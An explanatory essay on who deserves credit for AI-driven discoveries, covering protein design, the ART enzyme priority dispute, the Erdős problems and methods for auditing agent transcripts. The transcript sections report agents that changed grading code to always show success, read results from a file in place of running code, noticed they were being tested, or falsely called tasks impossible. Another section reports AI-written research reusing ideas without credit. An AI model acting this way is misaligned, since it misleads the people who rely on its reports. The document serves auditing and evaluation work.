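People who explain AI discoveries also need credit. Under the usual rules, a mathematician who spends a year making sense of a machine's proof may get little, having produced neither the theorem nor the proof. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), the outcome of a meeting of 32 mathematicians two weeks after the release, recommends that universities change their incentives as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts, and that large collaborations credit those who take part.

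### A published prompt and an annotated trace

Two other projects disclosed more about what people did. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) described a campaign to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work this way. Two Claude models designed 1,320 proteins against 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. They found that 354 (27%) worked, with at least one working design for 14 of the targets.

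Anthropic also published its prompt, which is roughly 30,000 tokens long, or more than 20,000 English words. For an analytical chemistry task in the same post, Claude got a two-sentence prompt. Both runs started from "a single prompt", so that phrase alone doesn't indicate how much instruction Claude received. Because the longer prompt is public, a protein designer can judge how much of the expertise it already contained.

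Anthropic says that after that, people approved Claude's requests for things like network access, kept the infrastructure running and ordered the designs for testing, but gave no scientific guidance once a run had started. Claude chose where on each target the designs should attach, produced and improved candidates, and decided which ones to submit. It did this with specialist protein-design models that other researchers had built and made public, and with up to 12,500 hours on high-end graphics processors for the runs that covered many targets at once.

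This might qualify as essentially autonomous by Feng and colleagues' standard. It is harder to say what Claude added to the tools. Anthropic compares its hit rates with the 10 to 15% typical of protein-design campaigns, but that figure comes from a public database, and those campaigns had different targets and budgets. The better evidence comes from targets Adaptyv Bio had used in competitions. On one, 40% of the designs from one Claude model worked, compared with 3.7% of the participants' designs. Even this comparison doesn't hold computing power equal. A fair test would give experts the same specialist models and the same number of processor hours.

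The campaign is a good example of openness about how results were selected. Anthropic reports the total number of designs, the target on which none of 90 designs clearly succeeded, and a sixteenth target that it left out because the laboratory data were inconclusive. It also released the experimental data.

The second project is a collaboration between OpenAI and molecule.one, a company with an automated chemistry laboratory. They found that a compound called TEMPO increases the yield of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction used to make certain drugs. The companies later published a shortened, 9,574-word version of the model's reasoning, which marks when and how chemists guided the model. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who led the project at molecule.one, writes that the system "operated largely autonomously".

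The same post describes a lot of steering by the chemists. They set the goal of improving Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing and suggested broad strategies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then generated and ranked proposals in three phases. After each phase, chemists reviewed the highest-ranked proposals and wrote prompts to guide the model. After the first phase, for example, they had it keep the range of starting materials fixed and explore different reaction conditions. The model had begun with an idea about green solvents and turned it into a question about how the reaction works. It changed direction again after this instruction.

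GPT-5.4 suggested TEMPO, which the chemists hadn't considered as a systematic way to raise the yield. But the model proposed it as a probe for studying the reaction's mechanism and predicted that it probably wouldn't raise the yield. The laboratory ran 10,000 experiments in two cycles, and TEMPO had an effect that the other oxidants tested did not. According to sjastrzebski, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and never found the effect if fewer experiments had been available.

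That gives the laboratory much of the credit, in the sense that the result depended on it. The company that owns the laboratory published the post and has an interest in claiming credit, but the point is plausible because a doubtful idea is more likely to be tested when tests are cheap. "Largely autonomously" is a generous description of a project in which people redirected the model several times. The project looks like a C on Aletheia's scale. Readers can reach that conclusion because the trace marks the interventions, although somebody chose what to cut from it.

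### Is it fair to say that "the AI discovered it"?

OpenAI's argument about authorship also supports this description. If a model found the idea and worked out the proof, it is false to say that the person at the keyboard made the discovery. The customs of human science support this, since a supervisor who suggests a problem to a doctoral student isn't normally credited with discovering the theorem the student proves. The people in the eigenweights project had a similar role, so by that custom the discovery belongs to Aletheia.

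The main objection to saying that a model made a discovery is that it leaves out the people who chose the problem, collected the data, built the specialist tools and threw away the failures. Galileo didn't say that his telescope had discovered the moons of Jupiter, because he had decided where to point it and had understood what he saw. A company that credits its model may also leave out people who had the idea earlier, as some biologists complained about Anthropic's enzyme.

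The phrase is also good publicity, which is a reason to be careful with it. AGMAI asks labs not to treat mathematical results as marketing for their models. According to Feng and colleagues, mathematicians now have a reason to exaggerate too, because overstating the AI's part in a paper brings the paper more attention. So independent authors' accounts of how much an AI did for them aren't automatically reliable.

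Whether an AI system should be credited as a discoverer or described as a tool depends on which parts of the work it did. Aletheia supplied the idea and the execution for the eigenweights, so it is fair to say that it "discovered" them. In the protein campaign, Claude's role was closer to a scientist's than to a tool's, since it decided how to use tools that others had built. "Claude designed the binders" is accurate, provided that the prompt and the specialist models are mentioned nearby.

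The claim "GPT-5.4 discovered that TEMPO raises the yield" is much weaker, because the model proposed the compound for another reason and the experiments revealed the effect. It would be better to write, still in one sentence, that GPT-5.4 suggested testing TEMPO, chemists steered the search, and an automated laboratory found that the compound raised the yield.

A simple check is to imagine a person in the AI's place, with the same instructions and help, and ask whether colleagues would call that person the discoverer. They probably would for the eigenweights. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this check for the 362 OpenAI results without published prompts, because they don't know what the instructions were.

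## Did the idea come from the AI, from its users or from earlier work?

An AI system can do every step of a project and still get its main idea from someone else. The idea may come from a paper it found during the project, its training data, a user's private notes or a hint in the prompt. People also borrow ideas without noticing, but they can usually say which papers they have read. A language model can't check a list of its training documents, so its claim that an idea is new is weak evidence.

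### What Anthropic's agents found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a molecular system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic calls it ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and earlier studies had identified the one in ART. The new finding is that its gene lies next to a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

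CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, also has an array of repeats, which stores the guides that direct CRISPR's enzyme to its target. The excitement about ART comes from this resemblance, which so far is only in layout. ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays. ART's array produces separate short RNAs, which make up as much as 8% of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so it probably does something. Anthropic's scientists don't know what, and they haven't shown that ART's enzyme is active.

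The search began with one research brief, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). It asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. Anthropic described the search in a public announcement and in a technical preprint, which differ in places:

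| | Announcement | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the search | About 950 agents, 21 hours | 949 agent sessions, 21.5 hours |
| Starting material | More than 200,000 reverse transcriptases | About 200,000 clusters of enzymes |
| Candidates | 3,500 candidate systems | 3,564 candidate families of partner genes |
| Reports for people to read | 20 | 19 |
| Human part | "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work" | None during the search; afterwards "the authors directed the analysis" |

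Most of the differences are rounding, but the accounts also describe the candidates differently. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 reverse transcriptase systems and narrowed them to 20, which suggests a single shrinking pool of enzymes. In the preprint, the agents first collected enzymes and then scored the families of genes found near them, so dividing 3,564 by 200,000 doesn't show how selective they were.

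Constantin also describes ART as a side path, so the numbers for this funnel are misleading about how it was found. An agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme.

### What the agents wrote and what the company wrote

The agent wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye" and called the DNA "spectacular". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report. These remarks are good evidence of how the agent came across the array, because it wrote them during the search, before there was an announcement to support. But they are only a few words from 949 sessions, and Anthropic chose which words to publish.

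Nearly everything else the public knows about the search comes from Anthropic. The preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, states that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and links this to signals inside the model. All six authors work for Anthropic. The company's announcement says that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists", and that phrase was still there after Anthropic edited the page on 28 October, a month into the dispute.

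Anthropic's documents don't quite agree about how much people directed the work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the preprint describes two phases. In the first, the search ran "without human intervention" and ended with the written reports. In the second, the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The announcement describes the human contribution as the "initial prompt and the lab work", which leaves out the authors' direction of the analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful in one respect, writing that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". He also called it a "Claude-led discovery".

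People also made an important choice before the search. Yoon and colleagues picked reverse transcriptases as their test case, and they explain that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and with RNAs encoded beside them. ART has the same combination. The scientists sent the agents to a promising enzyme family, though they may not have expected the repeats. A novice with the same model and budget might have picked a family with nothing left to find.

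### The claim from Copenhagen

Four days after the announcement, The New York Times published an article challenging it, which the Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that research.

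By his account, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had published none of this. They regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account.

Mestre's explanation of how this might have happened changed in emphasis. He told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. In an October interview with CNN, he said "It is essentially the same finding" (quoted in Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*). He has stopped using Claude, though he did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work and said he couldn't demonstrate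 that it had. According to the summary of the interview in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he thought it more plausible that the search relied on much more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied in September that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them. Anthropic didn't answer CNN's request for comment.

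The first part of the reply doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work is unpublished. It also doesn't contradict Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, who told the Times that "Many of us know about these systems." Specialists can know about something for years before anyone publishes it. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

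Only the second part matters for Mestre's original worry, and outsiders have to take it on trust. They can't infer it from Anthropic's general policy, because since 2025 the company's consumer terms have allowed it to train on the chats of users who leave a setting switched on. The statement may well be true of Mythos 5, but checking it would require a list of the model's training data.

Mestre could have had the finding first without Anthropic's agents getting it from him. His drafts and chats ought to have dates, so an independent biologist could compare them with the preprint separately on the enzyme, the repeats and the partner gene. The results might differ for each part, because Anthropic credits Claude with noticing both the array and the partner. Recul noted in mid-October that no outsider could yet compare the two sets of evidence.

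### Is an unexplained pattern a discovery?

Some biologists think the argument over who was first gives the finding too much importance. Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Harrington wants a high standard now for what counts as a discovery, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a new biological mechanism.

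Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary, noting that they demonstrated no gene editing and no clear mechanism. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin praised such systems as "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. This supports Mestre's suspicion about expertise, but not the one about a leak.

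Others were more impressed. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considers it a real change that an agent can take a broad instruction and decide for itself what in the data deserves attention. But he said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

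CRISPR's history supports both sides. Japanese researchers described its odd repeats in 1987 and said they didn't know their purpose. Francisco Mojica came across similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe a few years later. Experiments didn't confirm until 2007 that the repeats were part of an immune system. Harrington is right that noticing repeats is a long way from understanding them, but histories of CRISPR still begin with the people who noticed them. "Claude found an undescribed array next to a known enzyme" would have been a fair headline, subject to Mestre's claim. "Discovered a novel enzyme system" suggests to most readers that somebody knows what the system does.

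### Five routes and the records that would test them

The idea could have reached the agents' report in at least five ways. Each would leave different traces.

| Route | What would confirm it | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | The agent describes the repeats before any prompt or page mentions them, and fresh runs find them again | An earlier mention of the repeats in the agent's context |
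| A paper found during the run | A search result that describes the array, opened before the "by eye" remark | A complete log of searches without such a page |
| Published work learned in training | A training document that describes the array | A thorough search of the training data that finds nothing |
| User data | Mestre's chats or drafts in a training set or in the biology team's hands | An audited list of training sources, plus the access logs for his account |
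| Expert choices | Instructions or pilot runs that pointed towards such arrays, or reviewers who already knew of them and picked that report | The full history of prompts and pilot runs, and the reviewers' notes on all 19 reports |

These routes can combine. An agent may spot the repeats in the DNA by itself, but only because an expert told it where to look. It may also have read about related systems in training, including in Mestre's published work. He was the first author of a 2020 paper that predicted which genes work together with retrons, a kind of bacterial reverse transcriptase system. If Claude learned to look at neighbouring genes from papers like that one, it used published science as biologists normally do, and the preprint should cite those papers.

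The transcript alone can't show whether the agent discovered the array independently or remembered it. An agent that had half-learned about the array in training might look more closely at this enzyme than at thousands of others, then write in good faith that it saw the pattern by eye. Anthropic could test for this by giving the same agents altered DNA. If it scrambled the repeats and an agent still reported an array, the report would have come from memory. If it planted equally regular repeats beside an enzyme that has none and the agents found them, that would show they can find an array from the sequence. If the agents reported no array in the scrambled DNA and also found the planted repeats, memory could still have played a part in the real case, but it wouldn't be needed to explain the discovery.

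The close match with Mestre's work is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Two teams looking at that stretch of DNA would probably both notice twenty copies of a 200-letter sequence. Plagiarism investigators put more weight on shared mistakes and arbitrary choices, because people working independently seldom make the same ones. A report by Claude that called the enzymes "jumbotrons", for example, would be very hard to explain without copying, but no match of that kind has come to light.

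Most likely, experts chose where the AI looked, and it independently rediscovered something that other specialists had seen but not published. This judgement rests on incomplete public records, and Anthropic holds most of the records that could change it.

### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

A similar surprise in 2025 had a much clearer explanation. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages. Some build their own shell but have no tail, the part of a phage that attaches to a bacterium and determines which species it can infect. The same pieces nevertheless turn up in many species, and the team had spent years working out that they do this by taking tails from different phages.

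Before publishing this, the scientists gave the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that proposes, criticises and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with the correct one ranked first. Penadés was so startled that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, which presents an interview with the two scientists, says the system put forward the hypothesis "entirely on its own".

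New Scientist then looked at what the system had received, which included a 2023 paper by the same team. That paper had already reported that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. The researchers then thought the DNA could use only tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also use tails floating outside the cell, which explained how it spread between species. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

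The co-scientist made a connection that its users had taken years to reach, or at least it wasn't held back by an assumption that had misled them. Most of the idea, however, was already in what it had read. Penadés, like Mestre, first suspected that the company had seen private files, but a paper that Penadés himself had written and published was a better explanation.

This case is easier to judge than ART because the people who asked the question already knew the answer and what they had supplied. They could also have run the system again without the 2023 paper. If it still proposed the stolen tails, the paper in the prompt was unnecessary, though the model's training data could have included it.

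### Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found them in the literature, where mathematicians had published them, in some cases decades earlier.

The mistake came from the word "open". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that he marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Days earlier, Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had correctly described a similar result, writing that the model had settled a problem listed as open by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years before. The search was useful, but people retelling the account left out its most important detail, that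 the problem had already been solved.

Anyone reading the log could have settled this in minutes, because the model had cited the papers. The source is harder to trace when a model reproduces a published proof from its training data without citing it. Feng and colleagues, who later tried Aletheia on Erdős's problems, warned of this kind of "subconscious plagiarism". Models have since solved many problems that really were open, so the warning doesn't justify dismissing their proofs. But calling a problem "open" means only that one person didn't know of a solution or that one database didn't list one.

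The same applies to the literature search by the agent that found ART. Finding no earlier description is some evidence that none had been published, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the agent searched. Even a thorough search could not have found the Copenhagen drafts.

### How often AI research reuses ideas without credit

Individual disputes don't show how often AI systems present existing ideas as new. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi tried to measure this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled any of 50 research documents written by AI systems. Experts are usually asked to rate how novel an idea seems instead, but an expert who doesn't know the original paper will rate a copy as novel.

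The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%, either paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. Most of the other documents also resembled existing work to some degree, and only a few seemed completely new. The documents did not credit the originals. Automatic plagiarism detectors largely missed the copying because the documents reused ideas in different wording.

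With 50 documents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The systems that produced them are also around two years old. The experts were told to expect copying, which helped them find it but may have made them more likely to count ordinary resemblance as copying. Asking the original authors was a sensible check, though people may be quick to recognise their own ideas in someone else's work. Showing that models borrow more than people do would require checking human proposals for copying in the same way.

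The study's method is more useful today than its percentage. Before announcing that a result is new, a developer could pay a few specialists to try to show that it isn't. For ART, calling two or three people who work on phage reverse transcriptases might have turned up Mestre, or at least the "many of us" Shipman mentioned.

### Searching what the model learned from

The most direct way to find out whether a model learned an idea in training is to search its training data, which anyone can do for a few models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, which highlights the passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its trillions of tokens of training text.

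Word-for-word search, like the plagiarism detectors, misses ideas that the model has reworded or learned from a text in another language. It also finds irrelevant matches. The phrase "tandem repeat array" must appear in thousands of biology papers, which need not mention ART.

Finding the idea in the training data would still not prove that the model used it. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic approached this problem with influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for more in training. In larger models, the most influential documents tended to resemble the answer more in theme than in wording, so a search for matching words would have missed many of them. The method gives only approximate estimates, takes a lot of computation, and requires the model's weights as well as its training data.

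Only the developer has both for Claude, GPT or Gemini. A neutral auditor could partly get around this secrecy. Mestre could give the auditor distinctive phrases from his drafts, Anthropic could search for them in the training data of Mythos 5, and the auditor could report whether there was a match, without either side seeing the other's files. "Jumbotron" would be a good first query, since hardly anyone else would use the name of a stadium screen for an enzyme. Finding it near "reverse transcriptase" would be strong evidence that the training data included his drafts. No match would suggest that the drafts weren't there as written, but the data could still include a summary or a rewritten version.

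### Dates as evidence

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data often rely on dates. If the data end in March and a paper first appears in June, the model can't have learned the idea from that paper in training. In InnovationEval, dates ruled out the SDPO paper as a source for the first models tested, but not for GPT-6 Astra.

A cut-off date is also an incomplete guide to what an AI could have read. Developers usually give a single date, but later stages of training can add newer text. An agent with internet access can read papers published after the cut-off, so its search log has to be checked along with the date. Ideas also circulate in talks, posters, theses and shared code, which may have reached the web, and so the training data, long before the journal article.

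For ART, dates are almost no help with Mestre's main worry. His team published nothing, so Claude couldn't have learned the finding from their papers, whatever its cut-off was. The possible sources are private chats, which a cut-off for public text doesn't cover, and hearsay among specialists, which is undated. Newspapers have printed the nickname and described the repeats since September 2026, so a later Claude model could have learned both from the news. Any test of what Claude knew about the jumbotrons therefore has to use Mythos 5 as it was when the search ran, with no internet access.

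## What can a transcript show, and what is missing from it?

Outsiders have seen only a few words of the session transcripts that Yoon and colleagues cite as evidence of how Claude found ART. Access to all 949 sessions would settle only some questions, such as whether an agent described the repeats before any person or web page had mentioned them to it.

### From the strongest evidence to the weakest

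*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as instructions and tools. The execution is the loop of model text, commands and results. The outputs are the finished work and any grading of it, including the grader's instructions.

Even the inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because the harness, the model's developer and the people who set the task may each add instructions. The agent also learns unintended information from its surroundings. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety test in which error messages displayed a folder called "benchmark". The model learned from this that it was in a test, and researchers noticed only later.

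The parts of a transcript that the model didn't write are usually the better evidence:

| Part | Who writes it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, token counts, model name | Harness | When the agent acted and how much text it used | Why it acted |
| Tool call with its result | The model writes the command, and the harness runs it and records the output | The action happened and returned this output | Whether the output means what the model thinks it means |
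| Prompts and later messages | People or harness | What the agent was told | What people tried before, and why they chose these words |
| Reasoning text | Model | What the model wrote before it acted | Whether that was its real reason |
| Summaries and final report | Model | What the model claimed | Whether the claim is true |

In the invented picture-classifier run, a command to start the training script followed by a score is strong evidence that the script ran. The model's statement "I have now tested all four orders" is only a claim, but a reader can check it by counting the commands. A tool call with no result shows only that the model issued a request.

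Tool results can mislead too. A script can print "accuracy 0.93" to the log without training anything, so an auditor has to read the script as well as its output. Kirgis and colleagues list real examples. Some agents were supposed to reproduce a study's figures by running its code but read them from a text file instead, and others changed the grading code so that it always reported success. The final scores looked normal, and people discovered the problem from the logs.

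Reasoning text is weaker evidence because a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer. But it proves that the model had written an idea down by a certain point, and disputes over credit are often about that. Reasoning text is also more believable when it counts against the model, as with Claude Fable 5's admission about its reruns in InnovationEval, because the model has no obvious reason to invent such an admission.

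### What the log doesn't contain

Developers often withhold the reasoning text or release a summary in its place. A summary of a long proof search may leave out the failed attempts, and the reader can't tell whether a person or a paper supplied an idea that appears without explanation.

Compaction can remove part of the log as well as part of the model's context. If the harness saves only the current context, the forty scores that an agent compared on the first day may be gone by the third. A harness can avoid this by writing each message to disk before compaction.

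Developers keep some transcripts private, including those behind OpenAI's October results. Even a complete transcript can mislead if the developer picked it from many, for the same reasons that a single good score can.

A transcript usually doesn't include conversations between people. The TEMPO project's transcript has the chemists' prompts, but if one of them said over lunch that reaction conditions looked more promising than new starting materials, only the people at the table know where that idea came from.

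The transcript, like the model's context, leaves out earlier drafts of the prompt. The final prompt can contain much of what people learned from failed trials. A reader who sees only the successful run will credit the model with avoiding mistakes that the prompt had ruled out.

Most of these gaps hide what people did, which makes the AI look more independent than it was. A single message in which a scientist supplies the key idea can disprove a claim that the AI worked autonomously, but the absence of such a message from the transcript isn't enough to prove the claim. Somebody also has to ask the people involved and look at the earlier trials.

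### Too much to read

Suppose a large run produces 210 million tokens, which 949 sessions would reach at an average of about 221,000 each. At 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person would need

210,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 10,500 hours

to read about 157 million words. That is more than five years of full-time work. Much of the text would be program output that a reader can skim, but reading just a tenth of it properly would still take about six months.

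Auditors therefore use language models to search transcripts. Two common tools are Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, an open-source library for the logs of the Inspect harness. The auditor writes a question and defines the possible answers. The tool sends each transcript, or a piece of it, to a language model, which returns a label and an explanation. Inspect Scout also has the model cite the messages that support the label, so a person can check a claim about a thousand-page log by reading a page or two.

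Kirgis and colleagues used Docent to check whether agents had really failed the tasks they were marked as failing on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks. Two language models read each agent's instructions, log and answer, along with the official solution but not the official grade, and judged whether the answer deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions and database errors.

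Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about 10.4 tasks out of 50 before and 10 out of 25 after, so the agents had almost never solved a faulty task reliably. In the official scores, mistakes in the test had counted as failures by the agents. Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of the same faults, which is good evidence that the faults were real.

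### Seven steps of an audit

Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out a procedure for this kind of work. They illustrate it with agents that did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity exercises. The table also applies the steps to an invented audit of a company's claim that nobody gave its agents scientific guidance after the first prompt.

| Step | Cybersecurity example | Audit of the autonomy claim |
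|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Find out whether the low scores are valid | Test whether people guided the agents |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Collect 1,247 complete transcripts from four models | Collect every session, including abandoned ones, and list any that are missing |
| 3. Explore them | Read some low-scoring runs, in which agents call steps "too dangerous" | Read some sessions in full, and the start and end of many others |
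| 4. Refine the question | Did refusals cause the failures? | Did any human message after the first contain scientific advice? |
| 5. Build a scanner | Ask a model to sort each run into one of four types, from no refusal to persistent refusal | Ask a model to sort each message into approval, technical help or scientific advice |
| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a person's | The same, with a biologist doing the labelling |
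| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model | Publish the number of messages with advice, and quote them |

The second step needs to change when the subject is a discovery. Dubois and colleagues filtered out incomplete runs, which makes sense for comparing scores. But an auditor looking for selective reporting needs those runs most, because an account is likely to omit them.

The third step should come before the scanner because it shows what the scanner needs to look for. In the cybersecurity example, the researchers first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but reading the results showed that models refused in many other ways. Some never refused outright but gave up, claiming that the exercise was impossible. Someone who hadn't read any transcripts would be unlikely to include that in a definition of refusal.

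Scanners sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or report content that clearly isn't there. They are also less reliable on long transcripts, so Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting these. Splitting works for finding a failed command, but an auditor checking whether a paper's hypothesis came before or after the result needs to see both the beginning and end of the run.

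### How often the scanner is wrong

To estimate a scanner's error rates, people label a sample by hand and compare their labels with the scanner's results. The sample must include items the scanner didn't flag, because some of those may be items it missed.

Suppose a scanner flags 300 of 10,000 human messages as scientific advice. A biologist reads 100 of the flagged messages and agrees about 80. The scanner's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is therefore about 80%, and the 300 flags contain about 240 real cases. She also reads 200 of the 9,700 unflagged messages and finds advice in two of them. One per cent of 9,700 is 97, so the scanner's recall, the share of real cases that it flags, is about

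240 ÷ (240 + 97) ≈ 71%.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) ≈ 0.75.

A perfect scanner scores 1. The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on only two misses. Finding two in 200 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 3.6%, which would put recall between 95% and 41%. For an autonomy claim, this uncertainty matters more than the false alarms, because a person can reject a false alarm in a minute, but one missed message could refute the claim. Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise auditors looking for rare and serious events to concentrate on avoiding misses.

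Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals, measured on 400 hand-labelled samples. That is excellent, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher labelled the samples. It is also unclear which model produced the score, because the guide names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. This matters because the guide itself advises validating again whenever the model changes. After this check, the researchers refined their definition of refusal and compared the scanner with the same labelled set again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using samples that were not used in the refinement, since a definition adjusted to fit one set of examples may do worse on others.

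Some critics object that if one language model checks another, the checker needs checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is right for many questions. For the rest, the hand-labelled sample is a safeguard, but it protects against misses only for behaviours someone thought to look for.

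### Fifty claims and three kinds of record

How well an auditor does also depends on how the record is organised. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with three AI research systems that had each worked on classifying stars whose brightness varies: their own DiscoveryAgent, an AI scientist called Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent that they repeatedly told to continue.

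The team took 50 claims from each system's final report and falsified 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections. They used eight kinds of falsification, such as changing a number, exaggerating an effect, removing a stated limitation or claiming a check that never took place. An audit agent then received the claims and the system's records, and had to label each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Claude models had inserted the errors, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as auditors.

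With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 score of 0.965, about what an auditor would score by finding 24 of the 25 false claims and raising one false alarm. It did less well with the records of the other two systems, and the gap was wider for auditors using two other GPT-5.6 models. With only the reports, the Sol auditor's scores fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

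The results without records are below the 0.67 that calling every claim false would have scored. But only "misrepresented" counted as a detection, so an auditor that sensibly answered "uncertain" when it had nothing to check would also have scored low.

The three systems kept very different records. DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis through a series of requests to sub-agents. After every request, it saves the state of the main agents' conversations, so an auditor can read a conversation as it stood before a compaction. It also saves a readable version of the request and its result, and keeps every version of the code, labelled by round and request. Kosmos provided 50 separate bundles of notebooks, notes and files, and the coding agent left everything in a single working folder.

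The errors that auditors missed show why this matters, because the evidence was there each time:

| System | Falsified claim | Auditors who caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Data coverage in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a file that the data summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos | Confusion between two rare classes of star cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In a notebook's output, not the main results table |
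| Coding agent | Warning removed about using the same data to choose the model and to evaluate it | 0 of 3 | Spread over several experiments |
| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed results from different versions of the model |

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of an auditable system, which is one whose claims others can check with far less effort than the research took. A system fails if people have to reconstruct its reasoning from logs by hand. The AI Scientist did not meet this standard, because evaluators spent hours in its code and logs working out what one of its experiments had really optimised. The definition is stricter than necessary now that a model can do much of the reconstruction, but the missed warning shows that a model can fail at it too. Some agents' work is also easier to trace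 than others'. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could automatically trace 63% of the numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers, but only 8 to 17% for each of the seven agents from other developers.

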